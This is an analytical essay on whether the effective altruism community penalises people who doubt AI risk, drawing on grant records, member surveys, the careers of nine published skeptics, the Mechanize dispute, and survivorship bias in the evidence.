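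Impressions of funders can also be badly wrong. In the discussion where MacAskill commented, another user complained that funders favored AI and other longtermist projects, and recalled hearing that only about 10 percent of Open Philanthropy's money went to anything else. The user later added that the figure seemed wrong. Someone who had heard the figure but not the correction would have had good reason to hide their doubts about AI risk.

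Coefficient Giving still hosts the announcement of the 2023 winners, which says the funder remains interested in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. A newer note at the top warns that some of the content may be outdated.

### What a list of grants leaves out

Public grant records list only successful applications, which limits their use as evidence of bias. Suppose two funders have each made 100 grants, 95 to people worried about AI and 5 to skeptics.

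| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from worried researchers | 190 | 190 |
| Grants to them | 95 (50 percent) | 95 (50 percent) |
| Applications from skeptics | 10 | 50 |
| Grants to them | 5 (50 percent) | 5 (10 percent) |

The two funders' public lists are identical, but Funder A accepts skeptics and worried applicants at the same rate, while Funder B accepts worried applicants five times as often as skeptics. Even the full table wouldn't prove that B is biased, because the skeptics' proposals might have been worse. It wouldn't clear A either, because forty other skeptics may have wanted to apply to A but stayed away after a colleague told them not to bother, and they would not appear in any record.

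Grant records can also make it hard to tell what the money funded. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a record from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the $225,000 that went to the six skeptical winners. Good Ventures files the award under potential risks from advanced AI, so a researcher adding up that category would count prizes for essays that play down the danger as spending prompted by it.

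Grants to institutions can make a funder look more supportive of skepticism than it was. Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, but that money was clearly not support for *Democratising Risk*, which some of her reviewers wanted to suppress for fear of losing such grants. Money for the Global Priorities Institute also paid for research on many subjects by people with different opinions. A record would show that a funder was willing to pay for skepticism only if it showed that the funder knew what the researcher planned to argue and supported the project anyway.

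Funders hold better evidence than they publish. A funder could have a few hundred old applications rated with the names removed, as researchers could do with Forum posts, and check whether skeptical projects won grants less often than other projects of equal quality. Removing names would not hide applicants' opinions, which often determine what they propose. The ratings would also miss people who never applied, and counting them would require an anonymous survey.

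## Careers and standing of people who voiced doubts

No EA survey appears to have included a direct question about whether members have lost a job, a grant or a friend because they doubted AI risk. Some have included questions on related topics, such as why members are unhappy, why they leave and how free they feel to contradict their employers.

### What the surveys asked

Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 members who answered between December 2023 and January 2024. The survey invited them to explain any dissatisfaction with the movement, and 304 did. Of those, 16 percent said too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. That is about 49 people, or 12 percent of all respondents. Leadership, scandals, and diversity and inclusion each came up slightly more often.

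Some of the 49 may well believe that AI is dangerous but want more money to go to malaria nets or farm animals. The researchers separately counted complaints about groupthink, overconfidence and undue deference, which are closer to what skeptics complain about and weren't among the five most common reasons.

Members who care more about AI risk are happier in EA. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, found that people who favoured longtermist causes were more satisfied with the community. In the 2024 survey, satisfaction was most strongly linked to prioritising AI risk and building the EA movement. But how highly people ranked AI risk made little difference to whether they expected to still be involved in three years, and about 86 percent of all respondents thought they probably would be. Either members who rank AI risk low are a little less happy but not unhappy enough to leave,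 or the unhappiest had already left and weren't surveyed.

The evidence about people who left is older and predates the movement's heaviest spending on AI. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spoke to about 20 people who knew a lot about retention, most of them local group organisers. They said members left mainly because they couldn't contribute, didn't fit in or fell out with people, burned out, or went through events such as moving house or having a child. In the 2019 EA Survey, 30 percent of respondents who knew someone who had drifted away attributed it partly to bad experiences with other members. Not fitting in could include being the only person in a group who thinks AGI is a long way off, but neither source includes that example.

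*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on EA work. About 30 percent thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, and 35 percent disagreed. Respondents greatly overestimated how much the others supported the shift. The organisers of the 2022 criticism contest wanted to dispel this kind of misperception, known as pluralistic ignorance. It can reinforce itself, because people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer.

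A researcher on the larger EA Survey disputed that the movement is lukewarm about AI risk. In that survey, more than 500 people employed by EA organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity above every other cause. If so, a skeptic who fits in at a local meeting may still be badly outnumbered at work, where the stakes are higher.

In the *Polis cluster poll*, taken soon after FTX collapsed, 220 people voted on statements that participants had submitted. The results highlighted one as typical of a particular group of voters: "I don't believe in longtermism and I don't feel like I can mention that". Anyone who believes in longtermism has to disagree with that statement, and so does anyone who rejects longtermism and feels free to say so. The share who agreed would therefore be weak evidence of how safe it is to disagree, unless one also knew how many respondents rejected longtermism. The format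 does at least protect participants. One respondent quoted in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, which reports an anonymous call for opinions from 2024, wanted more discussions of this kind because participants can stay anonymous.

In early 2024 Vasco Grilo invited people to rate how much pressure they felt against publicly contradicting their manager or organisation. Five of the twelve who answered chose "extreme pressure". Three of those five worked outside EA, as a civil servant, a lawyer and a call-centre operator, and the other two named no employer. The three respondents who named an EA employer, including Grilo, reported mild pressure or none. Grilo had publicly questioned the case for his own organisation's work on famine after a nuclear war and still enjoyed working there, though he guessed that most Forum users with his opinions would have kept them to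 themselves. The form had spaces for the respondent's name and manager, and anyone could read the answers, so it was a poor way to reach people who were afraid to speak out.

An earlier experiment, from 2019, collected more than 100 anonymous opinions that people said they would hesitate to voice in front of their peers. One critic of the exercise thought the worry was mostly misplaced, because EA members lose standing for bad arguments and not for strange conclusions. Another user replied that only people who challenged the majority lost standing for bad arguments. This user said that people who rejected utilitarianism had to defend the decision to a room full of philosophy graduates, while nobody asked utilitarians to explain their view. People who doubt AI risk are probably in a similar position. Even if they are never penalized for the view itself, they might lose standing more often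 because others ask them to defend it more often.

An existing survey could easily add a direct question. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) reported 609 valid responses. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 4 percentage points. If a quarter of respondents were skeptical about AI risk, the margin for them alone would be about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish a common experience from a rare one. The survey would also have to ask people worried about AI the same question, since some of them hold back their views too.

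### Nine people who published doubts

Without such a survey, the next best evidence is what happened to particular people. It is easy to pick cases that suit either side, so the table includes nine writers whose doubts and criticisms come up repeatedly in this debate, regardless of what happened to the writers.

| Person | Doubt or criticism | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | The classic arguments for AI risk had received too little criticism (2020) | Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
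| Katja Grace | Counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk (2022) | Lead researcher at AI Impacts |
| Eli Lifland | Hesitation about high estimates of near-term risk (2022) | Co-author of AI 2027 |
| Nuño Sempere | Skepticism about very high estimates of doom (2023) | Co-founder of Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for emerging catastrophes |
| David Thorstad | Papers and blog posts against common claims about existential risk | Philosophy professor at Vanderbilt University |
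| James Fodor | Critiques of AI risk and early AGI (since 2018) | Researcher in cognitive neuroscience, University of Melbourne |
| titotal | Critiques of AI doom and AI 2027 | Still posting under a pseudonym |
| Carla Zoe Cremer | *Democratising Risk* (2021) | Doctoral research at Oxford |
| Luke Kemp | *Democratising Risk* (2021) | Author of *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse |

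Garfinkel is the clearest example of a critic who prospered. He went on to run one of the best-known organisations working on AI governance. But he criticised the quality of particular arguments, not the importance of the subject, and an organisation that studies AI governance has good reason to want a director who can spot a weak argument.

Grace already had a secure position as a co-founder of AI Impacts when she published her counterarguments. EA readers applauded them, but people outside EA did not come to see her as a skeptic, and some suspected her group of stirring up fear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected EA money had influenced how AI Impacts asked AI experts about extinction. Grace answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern.

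Lifland moved furthest towards concern, from hesitation in 2022 to leading the timelines forecast for AI 2027 three years later. He may have become more worried because he followed the evidence as AI improved very quickly, or because the movement had a lot of money and attention for people who were worried. His career is consistent with both explanations, though his readiness to accept titotal's corrections suggests that he still changes his mind in response to evidence.

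Thorstad, Fodor, Cremer and Kemp were all based at universities, so the movement's disapproval of their work could not end their careers. Thorstad later edited a book on longtermism with Hilary Greaves, the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, where he had worked. He still argues his case to new audiences, as in the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. But Cremer and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over their paper.

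Titotal's employer may never have connected the pseudonym to the person, so titotal's career is useless as evidence, but the pseudonym itself has a good reputation. JWS (2023), a Forum user who gives out joke awards each December, named titotal among the best posters of the year and Thorstad among the best writers elsewhere, while noting disagreements with both. A year later JWS praised titotal again for a painstaking check of other people's estimates about charities for animals and the global poor, which was useful to readers with no interest in AI.

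Four of the nine went on to work for organisations focused on AI or global catastrophes, and all four had only partial doubts or later dropped them. Those who rejected more of the movement's case earned their living elsewhere. This pattern could arise because organisations shut out committed skeptics, or simply because people who think AI catastrophe is very unlikely have little reason to spend a career preventing it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding committed skeptics who applied for such jobs, and none of the nine is known to have been turned down for one.

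### Anger at Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2025 they founded Mechanize to speed up the automation of work. Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor", and that the movement now treated slowing AI down as sacred. He still considered himself an effective altruist, since he wanted to use evidence to do good and cared about strangers and animals. At one point his comment had a score of −1. A reader who found his defence unpersuasive asked others not to vote the comment below zero, saying it deserved a hearing.

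Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, used the words "sellout" and "traitor", and several commenters rejected them. One saw no betrayal because the founders had taken little from Epoch's funders beyond skills and a reputation. Another pointed out that Barnett had argued in public against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so he had never joined the cause he was accused of betraying. A third looked up both words and argued that Barnett was not a sellout, because a sellout abandons his principles for advantage and Barnett was acting on his. This commenter was less sure about "traitor", since many people had thought of Epoch as an AI safety organisation and of its staff as colleagues.

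The more careful critics argued that donors had paid for research on AI trends to make AI safer, and that Mechanize's founders had been trained with that money and then started a company to accelerate AI. Barnett replied that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that it didn't plan on "meaningfully making use" of data or tools from his earlier jobs. Chris Leong thought "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett answered that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence, even though he had denied it. He compared this to cult behaviour, and later conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument worse.

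Leong distinguished between arguing for a view and acting on it, which is the distinction that matters most for AI risk skeptics. A society can let philosophers argue that existence is bad and still arrest murderers. When Barnett described the dispute as a measured academic disagreement, Leong replied that it stopped being academic when Barnett founded a company.

Barnett's history supports Leong's reading. In December 2024, a few months before the company appeared, JWS named him one of the Forum's best posters for consistently high-quality work that often presented "an unorthodox view compared to the rest of EA". The accusations of treachery came after the company appeared, though Barnett's opinions were much the same as before. The comparison is imperfect because JWS and Elmore are different people, and Elmore might have been harsh about him earlier. A better comparison would be a researcher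 who left Epoch to build the same products while believing that AI was likely to kill everyone. If people had been just as angry at that researcher, they were objecting to building the products. If they had forgiven the researcher for sharing the movement's fears, Barnett would be right that his beliefs were part of the offence.

People who voice alarm about AI can lose standing as well. JWS praised Elmore alongside titotal in 2023. By the time of the Mechanize dispute, commenters were calling her movement fringe, and one thought she had knowingly given up much of her influence in EA because she found its manners too restrictive in what she saw as an emergency.

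The affair could still hurt skeptics who never start a company. Leong argued that Mechanize had made it harder for donors to support forecasting groups with a range of opinions, because they now had to worry about accidentally speeding AI up. Even a donor with no dislike of skeptics might notice that an analyst who thinks AI is safe has fewer qualms about leaving to accelerate it. She might then give the next grant to someone who doesn't think AI is safe, and the skeptic would never learn why. No donor has said publicly that they decided a grant on this basis, but donors now have a reason to penalise skeptics for what some other skeptics have done.

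### Fewer places for people who disagree

In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made AGI its main focus. An adviser there who thinks AGI is fifty years away can no longer do the job wholeheartedly, even if her colleagues all like and respect her. One Forum writer objected that 80,000 Hours used to help people compare causes and was now in effect telling them which one was best.

Other organisations had been moving in the same direction. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that an earlier group considering how EA should recruit mostly wanted to shift effort from promoting EA to promoting particular causes, and agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should turn one of its three annual conferences into an event about existential or AI risk. The Forethought Foundation used to fund doctoral students from many fields to research how to do the most good, but its successor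 studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI. A graduate student with Thorstad's interests and opinions would have fitted the old programme easily but would now find much less to apply for.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) observed that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. He wanted roughly half of the movement's online debate to be about making the transition to a world with AGI go well. He expected many people to disagree, which he thought was "great", and he wanted a movement that would still make sense if better-than-human AI took longer than ten years. But he proposed widening the range of AI problems that EA works on, and most of the new ones, such as the rights of AI systems or coups carried out with AI, matter much less to someone who doubts that AGI is coming.

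Pay also gives people a reason to set aside doubts about AI risk. MacAskill wrote that a technical AI safety researcher could start at some employers on around $1 million a year, including shares. A young programmer who isn't sure about AI risk can see how much she could earn if she were more convinced.

All of this can happen without anyone punishing a skeptic for speaking, and the organisations have a reasonable defence. If they believe AGI may arrive within a few years, spreading staff evenly across causes to keep dissenters comfortable would be a poor way to do the most good.

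The shift toward AI is also smaller than it looks from the Forum. When Yarrow Bouchard complained that AGI had taken over the movement, a commenter replied that the community and its leaders had changed more than the charitable work, and doubted that EA donors were spending less on animals and global health than in 2015. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that well over half of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 went to causes other than AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) found that at least half of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey thought each of the main causes deserved significant resources.

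The share of jobs open to skeptics can fall even if the number doesn't. If a movement with 300 AI jobs and 700 others adds 500 more in AI, the others drop from 70 percent of the total to 47 percent, but a skeptic can still apply for all 700. Skeptics do lose out when an organisation that used to serve every cause switches to AI, as 80,000 Hours did. Someone who doubts AI risk can still run a vaccination programme with EA money, but will have more trouble finding a job that involves deciding what the movement as a whole should do, where those doubts would have the most influence.

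JWS left a 2024 conference in London with a similar worry. Many people there thought AI safety was valuable but not overwhelmingly important, and hardly anyone JWS met was extremely pessimistic. JWS admitted that these were only impressions, and that JWS had strong opinions and had talked mostly to like-minded people. Yet it seemed to JWS that a group with much stronger views, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, controlled a lot of the money and power. JWS asked people how members could push back and got no clear answer.

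### Why visible careers look safe

The table lists only people who kept publishing long enough to be noticed, so the nine careers without a known sacking are less reassuring than they seem.

A survey of AI risk skeptics who are still active can miss those who left after speaking out. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who work for EA organisations and privately doubt the case for AI risk, 70 expect trouble and say nothing, while 30 publish their doubts. Six of the 30 lose a job or a grant, stop posting and find work in another field. Three years later, a researcher looking for active skeptics finds the other 24, all of whom have careers. She might conclude that speaking out is safe, although one in five of those who published lost a job or a grant. The rate could have been higher among the 70 had they published, if they kept quiet because they were on short contracts or had managers with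 strong opinions.

The table shows signs of the same sorting. Several of the most persistent critics had a university post or a pseudonym, and Grace had a group she had helped found. First-year employees of EA charities who write under their own names usually have none of these, and the table includes no one in that position.

Some skeptics who stop posting may do so for reasons unrelated to their views. Writers often give up blogs and change jobs for the ordinary reasons that West's informants listed. If three of the six who stopped posting in the example did so because they had children, the true rate would be one in ten, and the researcher looking at the 24 who remained could not tell that either.
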